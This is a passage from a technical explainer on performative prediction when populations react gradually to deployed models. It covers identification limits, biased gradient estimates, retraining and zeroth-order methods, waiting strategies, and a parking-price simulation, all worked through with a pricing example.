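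The proof depends on the seller not knowing $\lambda$. A seller who knew that $\lambda = 0.9$ could rule out world B and calculate the long-run demand of 3 from the figures 6 and 5.7. A second round at a price of 7 would also distinguish the two worlds, because demand would be 5.43 in world A and 5.55 in world B. Extrapolation methods use such differences.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Economists call this a failure of *identification*. Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identifiability" in 1949 to separate uncertainty due to the noise in a finite sample from uncertainty that even an infinite sample of the same kind wouldn't remove. Under the general definition in *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), a quantity is identifiable from what the learner observes if it has the same value in every world consistent with both the assumptions and the observations.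 Worlds A and B have the same distribution of first-round demand but different long-run revenue, so long-run revenue is not identifiable from one round.

Suppose that demand in one shop has a standard deviation of 1, so that revenue at a price of 7 has a standard deviation of 7. If the seller averages over $m$ identical shops in the same round, the mean squared error of the result, as an estimate of the long-run revenue in world A, is

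$$18.9^2 + \frac{49}{m} \approx 357.2 + \frac{49}{m}.$$

Noise contributes 49 to this error with one shop and only 0.49 with 100 shops, but the error with 100 shops is still more than 357. A larger sample brings the average closer to 39.9, which only makes the seller more confident of the wrong number.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, compares such problems to surveys in which some people don't answer. Surveying more people brings in more answers but also more missing ones. Similarly, each additional customer in the first round is another whose eventual behaviour the seller hasn't seen.

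Online companies have the same problem with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) warns that the effect during a test doesn't always predict the effect after users have changed their behaviour. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) addresses this problem for Google's search ads, where users gradually become more or less inclined to interact with ads.

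A quantity that isn't identifiable may still have useful bounds. Suppose the seller assumes that long-run demand is a straight line that doesn't go below zero at any price up to 10. Given the first-round line and the settled demand of 6, the slope of long-run demand must be between $-0.1$ and $-1$, so long-run revenue at a price of 7 is between 21 and 39.9. Manski calls this range an identification region. For decisions under this kind of uncertainty, he recommends criteria like minimax regret, which means choosing the action whose worst possible shortfall from the best action is smallest. If the only choices are 4 and 7, staying at 4 could cost up to 15.9 per round, while moving to 7 could cost at most 3. Under minimax regret the seller therefore raises the price, which is reasonable given what the seller knows but wrong in world A.

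### The gradient is missing too

An optimiser could do without the value of the long-run loss if it had the gradient. Write $p(z;\mu)$ for the density of the data when the population has parameter $\mu$, and $\mu^*(\theta)$ for the parameter it settles at under $\theta$. For the seller, this is long-run demand. Izzo and colleagues' formula for the gradient is equivalent to

$$\nabla L^*(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(\cdot;\mu^*(\theta))}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\big] + \left(\frac{d\mu^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(\cdot;\mu^*(\theta))}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\mu\log p(z;\mu^*(\theta))\big].$$

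These are again the learning and steering terms, but for the settled population. When the population reacts immediately, one deployment gives an unbiased estimate of the learning term but not of the steering term. If the reaction is gradual, the learner observes neither $\mu^*(\theta)$ nor its derivative, so one deployment gives no unbiased estimate of either term.

At a price of 7 in world A, the learning term is $-3$ and the steering term is $+7$, so the slope of the long-run loss is $+4$ and the seller should lower the price. But in the first round after the price rises from 4 to 7, demand is 5.7 and falls by only 0.1 for each unit of price. The two terms then appear to be $-5.7$ and $+0.7$, and their sum of $-5$ would lead the seller to raise the price further. World B produces the same first-round data, but its correct slope is $-4$, so the seller can't determine from one round whether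 to raise or lower the price.

The one-point gradient estimate has the same problem. If the seller deploys a randomly perturbed price near 7 while demand is still at 6, the estimate has a mean of $-5$ for any perturbation size. Liu and colleagues note this bias in a setting where each new data point depends on the previous one. Ray and colleagues prove that, for a fixed perturbation size and under geometric decay, the estimate's bias is at most proportional to $\lambda^n$ after $n$ rounds with the same model.

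Newer methods still need the estimate that a single deployment doesn't provide. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) presents a method that assumes no particular form for the distribution map. The method calculates how the loss would change on the current data, and estimates the population's response by deploying slightly different models. It then deploys a trial model and accepts it only if the measured improvement is close enough to the predicted one. The method assumes that each deployment gives independent samples from that model's own distribution $D(\theta)$, so it doesn't cover populations that react gradually.

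However, the acceptance test wouldn't detect a gradual reaction. Suppose the seller charges 4 and a small test change leaves demand at almost exactly 6. In one round, each unit added to the price appears to reduce demand by 0.1. The method would therefore predict a revenue of $7\times 6 - 4\times 0.3 = 40.8$ at a price of 7, which is 16.8 more than the current 24. The trial deployment would bring in 39.9, an increase of 15.9. That is 95% of the predicted increase, so the method would probably accept a price that earns 3 less per round in the long run. The prediction and the trial agree closely because both are based on customers who have barely begun to react.

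### Stopping after a random number of rounds

The two-worlds proof covers a single deployment, and leaves room for an estimator that sometimes uses many. Glynn and Rhee (2014), in *Exact Estimation for Markov Chain Equilibrium Expectations*, developed one for computer simulations of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. Their estimator gives an unbiased estimate of a long-run average even though every run is finite. For the seller it would work as follows:

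1. Draw a random number of rounds $N$ with no upper limit. For example, continue after each round with a chance of 95%, which gives 20 rounds on average.
2. Post a price of 7 for $N$ rounds and record the revenues $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$.
3. Calculate the increments $\Delta_1 = Y_1$ and $\Delta_k = Y_k - Y_{k-1}$.
4. Divide each increment by $q_k = P(N\ge k)$, the chance that the run lasts at least $k$ rounds, and add up the results:

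$$Z = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_k}{q_k}.$$

The sum includes the $k$-th increment with probability $q_k$ and weights it by $1/q_k$, so the increment's expected contribution equals its mean. All the increments add up to the long-run revenue because the intermediate revenues cancel.

Without random variation in demand, this works for the seller. The increments 39.9, $-1.89$, $-1.70$ and so on sum to 21. A run that ends after one round gives an estimate of 39.9 and a very long run gives one close to 2.1, but the average over all possible runs is exactly 21.

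Random variation makes this fail. Glynn and Rhee require the expected sizes of the increments to have a finite sum, so the increments must shrink towards zero. They point out that subtracting successive values of a Markov chain doesn't produce such increments. If the seller samples new customers in each round, $Y_k$ and $Y_{k-1}$ have independent random errors, so their difference stays just as noisy after demand has settled.

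The variance of $Z$ is then infinite. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the measured revenue in one round, with the same sample size every time. In a run that ends at round $n$, the last revenue $Y_n$ appears only in $\Delta_n$, with a weight of $1/q_n$, so it adds $s^2/q_n^2$ to the variance. Averaging over the possible lengths of the run gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) \;\ge\; s^2\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{P(N=n)}{q_n^2} \;\ge\; s^2\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{q_n-q_{n+1}}{q_n}.$$

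When $q_n$ falls from some value $q_a$ to half of that or less over a stretch of rounds, every denominator in the stretch is at most $q_a$, so these terms add up to at least $\tfrac12$. Since $q_n$ goes to zero, there are infinitely many such stretches, and the sum is infinite.

With a 95% chance of continuing and $s = 7$, runs that end at round 1 contribute at least 2.45 to the variance, those that end at round 50 at least 30, and those that end at round 100 at least 393. These minimum contributions rise because the squared errors grow faster with run length than the probabilities shrink.

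Up to a constant factor, the last sum is also a lower bound on the average absolute size of $Z$, so $Z$ has no well-defined mean. With fresh samples of a fixed size, the estimator is therefore not unbiased in the strict sense, and averaging many runs need not bring the seller closer to 21. Setting a maximum number of rounds makes the variance finite, but the estimator's target becomes the revenue in the last permitted round instead of the long-run revenue, so it is biased again.

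The seller could instead sample more customers in later rounds. *Unbiased estimators and multilevel Monte Carlo* (Vihola, 2015) describes such estimators with finite variance and finite expected computation, when the variance of the increments falls faster than the computation they require rises. With fresh samples, the variance falls only as fast as the number of customers rises, because halving the variance takes twice as many customers. If the seller samples $m_n$ customers in round $n$, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and $h_n = P(N=n)/q_n$, then the variance is at least $\sigma^2\sum h_n/(m_nq_n)$ and the expected number of customers is $\sum m_nq_n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their product is at least $\sigma^2\big(\sum\sqrt{h_n}\big)^2$. This is infinite, since $\sqrt{h_n}\ge h_n$ and the halving argument shows that $\sum h_n$ is infinite. The seller can therefore make either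 the variance or the expected number of customers finite, but not both.

### Following the same individuals

Glynn and Rhee solve this with *coupling*. They simulate two copies of the process, one a step behind the other, using the same random numbers for both. If the process is a contraction on average, the copies get closer, and the difference between them can serve as the increment. Its mean square then shrinks by a constant factor $b<1$ in each step, and the variance of $Z$ is finite if $\sum b^k/P(N\ge k)$ is finite. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo with couplings* (2017) builds on this with copies that meet exactly and then stay together, so every later increment is zero.

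A seller can't rerun a real market with the same chance events. But following the same people from round to round can remove much of the noise, as the spam-filter simulation in Izzo and colleagues illustrates. Each spammer has an original message $x^{\text{orig}}$ and a current version of it. In every round the spammer chooses a new version that is more likely to pass the filter $\theta$, but pays a cost for departing from the original and another for departing from the current version. With quadratic costs, the best choice is

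$$x_k = (1-\lambda)\,(x^{\text{orig}} - \varepsilon\theta) + \lambda\,x_{k-1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly spammers respond in the long run. The persistence $\lambda$ is the second cost's share of the two cost coefficients, so spammers who find it expensive to change quickly adapt slowly.

If the filter stays the same, subtracting each round's message from the next gives $x_{k+1}-x_k = \lambda(x_k - x_{k-1})$. This cancels the original message, which varies between spammers and makes a fresh sample noisy. The squared increments shrink by a factor of $\lambda^2$ per round, or 0.81 when $\lambda = 0.9$. This is less than the 0.95 probability of continuing, so the variance of $Z$ is finite if the loss changes smoothly with the message. If the learner picked the spammers at random at the start, the estimate is also unbiased for the whole population.

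People may also change abruptly. Under Ray and colleagues' interpretation of geometric decay, a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the population becomes aware of the model in each round. If each person changes only once, on becoming aware, the chance that a given person changes in round $k$ is proportional to $\lambda^k$, so the mean squared increment is multiplied by 0.9 each round instead of 0.81. This is still below 0.95, and the variance remains finite.

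Both calculations assume that people change only in response to the model. If a customer's purchases also vary from week to week for unrelated reasons, that variation is new in every round, and the variance of $Z$ is infinite again. The method also requires the same people to return every round, and most loan applicants don't.

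## Where do methods that ignore the gradual reaction end up?

Many learners use each round's data as if the population had already finished reacting. Retraining then moves toward a stable model, as it does when people react at once. A zeroth-order method that would otherwise find the optimum settles on a different model, which is closer to the stable one when people react more slowly.

### Retraining

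In each round, retraining deploys the model with the lowest loss on the previous round's data:

$$\theta_t = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_{t-1}}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Retraining requires no estimate of the long-run loss. It only scores models on the current distribution, and one deployment provides enough data to score them all. If the models stop changing, the population settles into the last model's long-run distribution, and retraining keeps that model only if it is stable. Retraining is therefore a search for a stable model, not for the long-run optimum.

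Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the population's response is weak enough. They assume that the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex and that its gradient with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in either the model or the data. They also assume that the transition map satisfies

$$W_1\big(\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta),\mathrm{Tr}(d';\theta')\big)\le \varepsilon\,W_1(d,d')+\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

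Here a single number $\varepsilon$ limits both how much of an old difference carries over to the next round and how strongly people respond to the model within a round. If $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)<1$, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. To see why, compare two runs of retraining whose distributions and models differ by a total of $s$:

1. After one round, the two distributions are at most $\varepsilon s$ apart.
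2. The best models for two distributions are at most $\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the distributions are, so the retrained models differ by at most $\varepsilon s\beta/\gamma$.
3. The total difference is now at most $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)s$. If this factor is below 1, Banach's theorem gives exactly one pair of distribution and model that retraining leaves unchanged.

When people react at once, the weaker condition $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma<1$ is enough. Brown and colleagues give an example that meets this condition but not the stronger one. The outcome is a number $d$, the loss is the squared error of the forecast $\theta$, so that $\beta/\gamma=1$, and the next outcome is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$. Retraining always forecasts the last outcome, so $\theta_{t+1}=1+2\varepsilon\theta_t$. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the forecasts go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing without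 limit. If the old outcome had no influence, the next outcome would be $1+0.6\,\theta$ and the forecasts would converge to 2.5.

Retraining diverges in this example because the old outcome adds to the response instead of diluting it, not because the reaction is slow. If the learner kept the forecast $\theta$ for ever, the outcome would settle at $(1+\varepsilon\theta)/(1-\varepsilon)$, so raising the forecast by 1 eventually raises the outcome by $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 1.5 when $\varepsilon=0.6$. A learner who let the outcome settle before every retraining would therefore diverge too.

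Geometric decay has no such build-up, because the response to the current model has a weight of only $1-\lambda$. Write $\kappa$ for the sensitivity of the distribution map $D$, meaning that $D(\theta)$ moves by at most $\kappa$ for each unit of change in $\theta$. In each round of retraining, the distance to the stable distribution then shrinks at least by the factor

$$\lambda+(1-\lambda)\frac{\kappa\beta}{\gamma}.$$

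This is below 1 whenever $\kappa\beta/\gamma<1$, which is the same condition for convergence as when people react immediately. A slower reaction therefore delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. With $\kappa\beta/\gamma=0.5$, the distance is guaranteed to halve within one round if people react immediately, and within 14 rounds at a persistence of 0.9.

Brown and colleagues' general theorem doesn't cover a persistence of $\lambda = 0.9$. Its condition can hold only if $\lambda$ is below one half, because their $\varepsilon$ is at least $\lambda$ and $\beta$ is never smaller than $\gamma$. Their example shows that no weaker condition would work for every transition map, but the condition is stricter than geometric decay requires. They also proved that $\kappa\beta/\gamma<1$ is enough for the population of equal groups that respond to successively older models.

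They simulated three such groups of loan applicants, each starting as a copy of a public dataset of 18,357 people. The bank used logistic regression on 11 features to predict who would get into financial difficulty within two years. Applicants could change some of their features to look safer, with a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Over 300 rounds, when applicants responded weakly or moderately, the bank's model reached high accuracy long before it stopped changing.

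With a moderate response, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, or 2.09% more when the bank retrained only every third round. The difference disappeared as the groups converged. None of these figures measures how close the bank came to the long-run optimum.

The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the whole distribution in every round. With finite samples, Brown and colleagues' guarantee requires $2\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)<1$, and the number of records needed per round grows exponentially with the number of features.

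### The distance between stable and optimal models

A learner might accept a stable model if it were close to the optimum. Brown and colleagues proved that if the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex and changes by at most $L_z$ for each unit of change in the data, and $\varepsilon<1$, then

$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{OPT}}-\theta_{\mathrm{S}}\|\le\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{OPT}}$ is the long-run optimum and $\theta_{\mathrm{S}}$ is any stable model. Let $r$ be the distance between them. The proof compares the two models on the stable model's own long-run distribution:

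1. The stable model is the best choice for this distribution. By strong convexity, the optimum's loss there is higher by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}r^2$.
2. The optimum has the lowest long-run loss, so its loss on its own distribution is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable distribution. Moving the optimum from its own distribution to the stable one must therefore raise its loss by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}r^2$.
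3. The two long-run distributions are at most $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}r$ apart, so this move can raise the loss by at most $L_z\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}r$.
4. Hence $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}r^2\le L_z\tfrac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}r$, and dividing by $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}r$ gives the bound.

Step 1 requires strong convexity. Without it, a model far from the stable one could do almost as well on the stable distribution, and nothing would limit $r$. The seller's loss $-\theta z$ is linear in the price, so $\gamma=0$ and the bound is vacuous.

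Suppose the seller pays a tax of $2\theta^2$ in every round, so that the bound applies. The loss becomes $-\theta z+2\theta^2$, and $\gamma=4$. A seller who takes demand as given sets the price at a quarter of demand, and the stable price is 2. The long-run optimum is 1.67, only 0.33 away. With $\lambda=0.9$, we have $\varepsilon=0.9$ and $L_z=10$, and the bound on this distance is 45, although no two prices can differ by more than 10.

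Much of the excess comes from the factor $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 9 here. Under geometric decay, the long-run distribution moves by at most $\kappa$ per unit of price, regardless of persistence, so $\kappa$ can replace this factor. For the seller, $\kappa=1$, so the bound falls to 5, which is still 15 times the true distance.

Izzo and colleagues simulated a spam filter with a strongly convex loss. Retraining with one gradient step per round ended with a loss about 10% above the optimum. The original seller, without the tax, does much worse.

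### The seller who retrains

A seller who retrains picks the price that would have earned the most at the last round's demand. Revenue at a fixed demand is proportional to the price, so the seller always picks the maximum price of 10, as long as anybody is buying. If the price has been 2 and demand is 8, raising the price to 10 lowers demand to 7.2 in the first round, and revenue jumps from 16 to 72. Demand keeps falling by 10% per round because nobody buys at this price in the long run. Revenue drops below 16 in round 16 and approaches zero.

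Small gradient steps that use only the learning term lead to the same model, and the persistence affects only how long this takes. In their earlier paper on the stateless case, Izzo and colleagues showed that with a linear loss and a linear response, the stable model is always twice the optimum, for example 10 when the optimum is 5. They also gave a case in which full retraining jumps back and forth between the two most extreme models and never reaches the stable one. A gradual reaction would make the jumps less frequent but wouldn't end them.

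### The zeroth-order method

Now suppose that the seller uses the one-point gradient estimate and treats each round's loss as if it were the long-run loss. The seller takes small steps, so that when the price is near $\theta$, average demand has had time to reach $10-\theta$. The seller then posts $\theta+\delta u$, where $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Only a share $1-\lambda$ of the response to this small change arrives in the same round, so average demand is

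$$\lambda(10-\theta)+(1-\lambda)(10-\theta-\delta u)=10-\theta-(1-\lambda)\delta u.$$

Multiplying the loss $-(\theta+\delta u)\big(10-\theta-(1-\lambda)\delta u\big)$ by $u/\delta$ and averaging over the two signs gives the mean of the gradient estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=-(10-\theta)+(1-\lambda)\theta.$$

Traces of earlier perturbations remain in demand, but they are independent of the current sign and average to zero, so they don't change this mean. The seller raises the price when the mean is negative and lowers it when the mean is positive. The price therefore settles where the mean is zero, at

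$$\theta=\frac{10}{2-\lambda}.$$

| Persistence $\lambda$ | Final price | Long-run revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.09 | 8.26 |
| 0.99 | 9.90 | 0.98 |

A seller who ignores the gradual reaction concludes that the price should go up even when it is already optimal. At a settled price of 5 and a persistence of 0.9, a test price of 5.5 brings in 27.2 on average and a test price of 4.5 brings in 22.7, although both would earn 24.75 in the long run. Testing over more rounds or with more customers doesn't remove this bias, because it is in the same direction every time.

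The same calculation works for other losses under geometric decay. For small perturbations, the mean of the gradient estimate is the learning term plus $1-\lambda$ times the steering term, both evaluated on the settled population. When $\lambda=0$, this is the correct gradient. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the weight on the steering term goes to zero, leaving only the learning term, which leads to a stable model.

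How far the method falls short of the optimum depends on the problem. For the biased coin with $a=b=0.2$, it settles at $\theta=a/(1-(2-\lambda)b)$. At a persistence of 0.9, it forecasts a 75.6% chance of heads when $X=+1$, close to the stable forecast of 75% and well short of the optimal 83%. But its average squared error is only slightly higher than the optimum, at 0.187 compared with 0.183. By contrast, the seller loses two thirds of the possible revenue at the same persistence.

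Izzo and colleagues found a similar decline in a simulation with a linear loss and many parameters. They gave each method 50 deployments and tuned its settings for the best final result. The zeroth-order method, which could wait longer to reduce its errors, fell further short of the optimum as persistence increased. In the slowest case, the old population's influence would take 64 rounds to fall by 99%, longer than the whole experiment.

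### Why retraining recovers from its bias

Retraining also uses data from a population that hasn't settled, so it is not obvious why it still reaches its target. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, studied an extreme case where the learner receives one data point per round, takes a single gradient step, and deploys the result immediately. Each data point depends on the previous one as well as on the current model, as when a loan applicant spends months building a credit history. The gradient on such a point is a biased estimate even of the learning term.

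Li and Wai proved that the expected squared distance to the stable model nevertheless falls as $1/k$ after $k$ rounds, the same rate as with independent data from $D(\theta)$. The constant in front is larger when the population takes longer to settle. The proof requires $\kappa\beta/\gamma<1$, a strongly convex loss, limited noise in the gradients, a response that changes smoothly with the model, and learner steps that shrink over time.

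The shrinking steps explain the difference between the two methods. As the model changes more slowly, the population has more time to catch up, and the data come from a distribution ever closer to $d_\theta$. This is enough for the learning term. The zeroth-order method must also estimate how people respond to a perturbation, but it makes a new perturbation every round, so people have had only one round to react to the latest one, however slowly $\theta$ changes.

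In one of Li and Wai's experiments, the learner forecasts a number whose average is $10+0.1\,\theta$. The method reached the stable forecast of 11.1 at the predicted rate. In this problem the stable forecast is also the optimal one, so the experiment can't measure what a learner loses by accepting a stable forecast that isn't optimal. In a second experiment, on credit scoring, the method converged slightly later when applicants adapted more slowly.

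Without strong convexity, Li and Wai guarantee only that the squared gradient of the performative loss falls to a level that depends on how strongly people respond, and more data don't reduce it further. They leave open whether their method would still converge with a correction for the steering term.

### Stability without assumptions about the population

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* removes nearly all these conditions, including the need for a long-run distribution. The result concerns *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, scored on the same data. Gradient descent with suitable steps is one of them if the loss is convex. The paper proves that any such algorithm produces a *stable sequence* of models, meaning that

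$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_t}[\ell(z;\theta_t)]\;\le\;\min_\theta\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim d_t}[\ell(z;\theta)]+o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that goes to zero as $T$ grows. The argument is short. No-regret algorithms have their guarantee even against an opponent who picks each loss after seeing the model, so it doesn't matter how the population chooses its response. What remains is the sampling error in each round, which averages to zero because the learner fixes the model before the data arrive. For convex losses, gradient descent closes the gap at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

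The inequality evaluates the alternative model on data that the learner's own models produced, rather than on data that the alternative would have produced. This choice of data determines the result for the seller. A seller who always charges 5 fails the test badly, because demand settles at 5 and revenue is 25, while a price of 10 would have earned 50 from the same demand. A seller who always charges 10 passes perfectly, even though demand dwindles, because no other price would have earned more from the same demand.

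Every stable sequence of prices drives this seller's average revenue to zero. The best fixed price in hindsight is always 10, so stability requires the average of $(10-\theta_t)\mu_t$ to go to zero. Since $\mu_t$ is at least $(1-\lambda)(10-\theta_t)$, the average of $(10-\theta_t)^2$ must also go to zero. Prices therefore approach 10 on average, and average revenue falls to zero.

The guarantee also covers a whole sequence of models and doesn't identify one the learner could keep. In the stateless case, the paper recommends choosing at random among the models deployed so far, partly because a single stable model may not exist. Even if one exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard when people respond strongly, which means computer scientists know of no efficient method and doubt there is one.

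*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes recent work by Moritz Hardt on retraining in stateful settings. That work splits the distribution map into a part that responds to the model and a part that doesn't. Under a specific form of this split, repeated retraining converges to the stable signals in the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar behaviour when language models are retrained. Neither result shows that the stable model is optimal, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops* leaves open under what natural conditions it would be.

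### An outside influence on the data

In round $t$ of Lee and Zrnic's model, the data come from

$$(1-\alpha_t)D(\theta_t)+\alpha_tP_t,$$

where $P_t$ is the outside influence and $\alpha_t$ is its share. Since the stable model can now move from round to round, they measure how much more loss retraining suffers in total than the sequence of stable models would. For a strongly convex loss, this excess is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance that the stable model moves. If the outside influence is constant, the excess stays bounded for ever.

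An outside influence can help, because it dilutes the response to the model. Retraining then requires only $(1-\alpha)\kappa\beta/\gamma<1$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest share that the outside influence ever has. In a credit-scoring simulation, a larger outside share reduced the excess loss when the outside influence was fixed, but increased it when the influence changed at random.

Lee and Zrnic also bound the excess loss of zeroth-order methods relative to the moving optimum. If the performative loss is convex in every round, the excess over $T$ rounds grows at most as $\sqrt T$ with two deployments per round and as $T^{3/4}$ with one, multiplied in both cases by 1 plus the total distance the optimum moves. But these results assume that people respond to the current model immediately and that the learner's models do not affect $P_t$.

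Geometric decay has the same formula, with $\alpha_t=\lambda$ and $P_t=d_{t-1}$, but in that case the learner's past models produced $P_t$. A seller who mistook leftover demand for an outside influence would look for the price that earns the most in the current round. That price also settles at $10/(2-\lambda)$, or 9.09 when $\lambda=0.9$.

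## Can the learner wait for the population to settle?

The simplest remedy is to keep each model in use for $n$ rounds and to measure the loss only in the last one. Write $B$ for the difference between the model's loss on the old population and its long-run loss. Under geometric decay, the bias after $n$ rounds is $\lambda^n B$, so it falls below a tolerance $b$ once

$$n \ge \frac{\log(B/b)}{\log(1/\lambda)} \approx \frac{\log(B/b)}{1-\lambda}.$$

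The approximation is good when $\lambda$ is close to 1. For the seller who raises the price from 4 to 7, $B$ is 21, and 29 rounds bring the error in revenue below 1. Getting it below 0.1 takes 51 rounds, less than twice as long. A slower reaction lengthens the wait much more. At a persistence of 0.99, the seller needs 303 rounds to get the error below 1.

Waiting also corrects the zeroth-order method that sent the seller's price to 9.09. If the seller holds each randomly perturbed price for $n$ rounds, a share $1-\lambda^n$ of the response to the perturbation arrives before the measurement, instead of $1-\lambda$. The same calculation as before then gives a final price of $10/(2-\lambda^n)$. At a persistence of 0.9, the results are:

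| Rounds per price $n$ | Final price | Long-run revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.09 | 8.26 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 20.6 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 23.9 |
| 20 | 5.32 | 24.9 |
| 29 | 5.12 | 24.99 |

After ten rounds, 35% of the response is still missing, but the seller already gets more than 95% of the possible revenue, because revenue changes little near its peak.

To choose $n$, the seller needs some idea of $\lambda$. A seller without one might wait until demand stops changing, but could easily mistake a slow reaction for a finished one. Under geometric decay, the change still to come is $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the change in the last round, or 9 times at a persistence of 0.9 and 99 times at 0.99. At 0.99, if demand fell by 0.02 in the last round, it still has almost 2 units to fall, and random variation would easily hide a drop of 0.02.

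### Two algorithms that wait

Ray and colleagues proved how quickly a learner can reach the long-run optimum in this way. Their first algorithm uses only loss values and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random direction $u$ of length 1, and deploy $\theta+\delta u$ for $n_t$ rounds.
2. Draw one data point from the population in the last round, and use its loss to calculate the one-point gradient estimate.
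3. Move $\theta$ against this estimate, with a step size proportional to $1/t$ in the $t$-th repetition. If $\theta$ ends up too near the edge of the permitted range, pull it back to leave room for the next perturbation.

The waits must get longer, but only slowly, as the learner approaches the optimum. Random errors in the estimates limit the learner's progress anyway, so the bias only has to shrink as fast as $1/\sqrt t$. Each extra round of waiting multiplies the bias by $\lambda$, so the wait $n_t$ only needs to grow as $\tfrac12\log t/\log(1/\lambda)$. With a persistence of $\lambda = 0.9$, the hundredth wait is about 22 rounds longer than the first.

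The second algorithm uses gradients. It assumes that the long-run data have the form $z=\zeta+A\theta$, where $\zeta$ has a fixed distribution and the learner knows the matrix $A$. The learner deploys $\theta$ itself for $n$ rounds, draws a data point $z$, and takes a step against

$$g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)+(1-\lambda^n)A^\top\nabla_z\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The first part estimates the learning term, and the second estimates the steering term, scaled down to the share of the response that arrives within $n$ rounds. For the seller, $A=-1$ and $g=-z+(1-\lambda^n)\theta$, so with small steps the price again settles at $10/(2-\lambda^n)$. A seller who knew $A$ could leave out the factor $1-\lambda^n$ and settle at 5. But knowing $A$ means knowing how strongly people will respond in the long run, which a learner can't find out from a single deployment. The gradient version therefore avoids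 much of the difficulty by assuming that the learner knows $A$.

The first algorithm needs on the order of $(d^2/r^4)\log(1/r)$ rounds to bring the root-mean-square distance to the optimum below $r$, and the second needs on the order of $(1/r^2)\log(1/r)$. Ray and colleagues write $\varepsilon$ for $r^2$ and give the rates as $\tilde O(d^2/\varepsilon^2)$ and $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)$, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. Apart from those factors, the rates are the same as when people react immediately.

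Persistence doesn't appear in these rates because it is treated as a constant. But the waits grow at least in proportion to $1/(1-\lambda)$ as persistence approaches 1, so the same number of updates takes more than ten times as many rounds at a persistence of 0.99 as at 0.9.

The proofs also require that the population follow geometric decay and that the long-run loss be strongly convex. To ensure strong convexity, Ray and colleagues use Miller and colleagues' conditions, including mixture dominance, with a response weak enough that $2\kappa\beta<\gamma$. For the first algorithm, they also assume that the loss is bounded. The seller's loss doesn't meet these conditions, but waiting still works for the seller.

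### Parking prices in San Francisco

Ray and colleagues tested both algorithms in a simulation based on SFpark, a pilot project that adjusted the price of street parking in San Francisco block by block. The project aimed to keep 60% to 80% of spaces occupied. About every eight weeks, it raised the hourly price by 25 cents if occupancy was above 80%, lowered it by 25 cents if occupancy was between 30% and 60%, and lowered it by 50 cents if occupancy was below 30%.

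Weekday occupancy between noon and 3 p.m. on the 600 block of Beach Street was 60.6% at the initial price of $3 and 41.1% in the last week at the final price of $4.25. A straight line through these two points falls by about 16 percentage points per dollar. Ray and colleagues used this line as the long-run response and estimated a persistence of 0.959 per week. Their loss was the squared distance from 70% occupancy, plus a small penalty for changing the price. With these figures, the loss is lowest at a price of about $2.40.

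In the simulation, both algorithms came close to the optimal price and the target occupancy, while SFpark's prices were too high. The gradient version got closer to the optimum when it waited longer between price changes. The version that used only loss values did better with short waits, because it needed many updates to average out its random directions. On four other blocks, Ray and colleagues ran the gradient version with 15 prices, each held for eight weeks, and the loss-only version with 120 prices, each held for one week. Both brought average occupancy closer to the target than SFpark did, at a lower average price.

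Weekly price changes probably worked despite such a slow reaction because of the choice of loss. Apart from the small penalty, the price affects this loss only through occupancy, so the learning term is almost zero and barely moves the learner away from the optimum. With $n=1$, the zeroth-order method would settle at about $2.60 on Beach Street, only 20 cents too high. At the same persistence, the seller from the pricing example would end up at 9.6 instead of 5.

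The estimated speeds are less convincing. Ray and colleagues considered eight weeks long enough for drivers to adjust, but at a persistence of 0.959, 72% of the gap remains after eight weeks. They estimated this persistence by assuming that drivers had fully adapted by the week before each price change, which is hard to reconcile with such slow adjustment. They also described the four connected blocks as adjusting at similar rates, but their estimates range from 0.793 to 0.996, so half of the gap closes in three weeks in the fastest block and in more than three years in the slowest.

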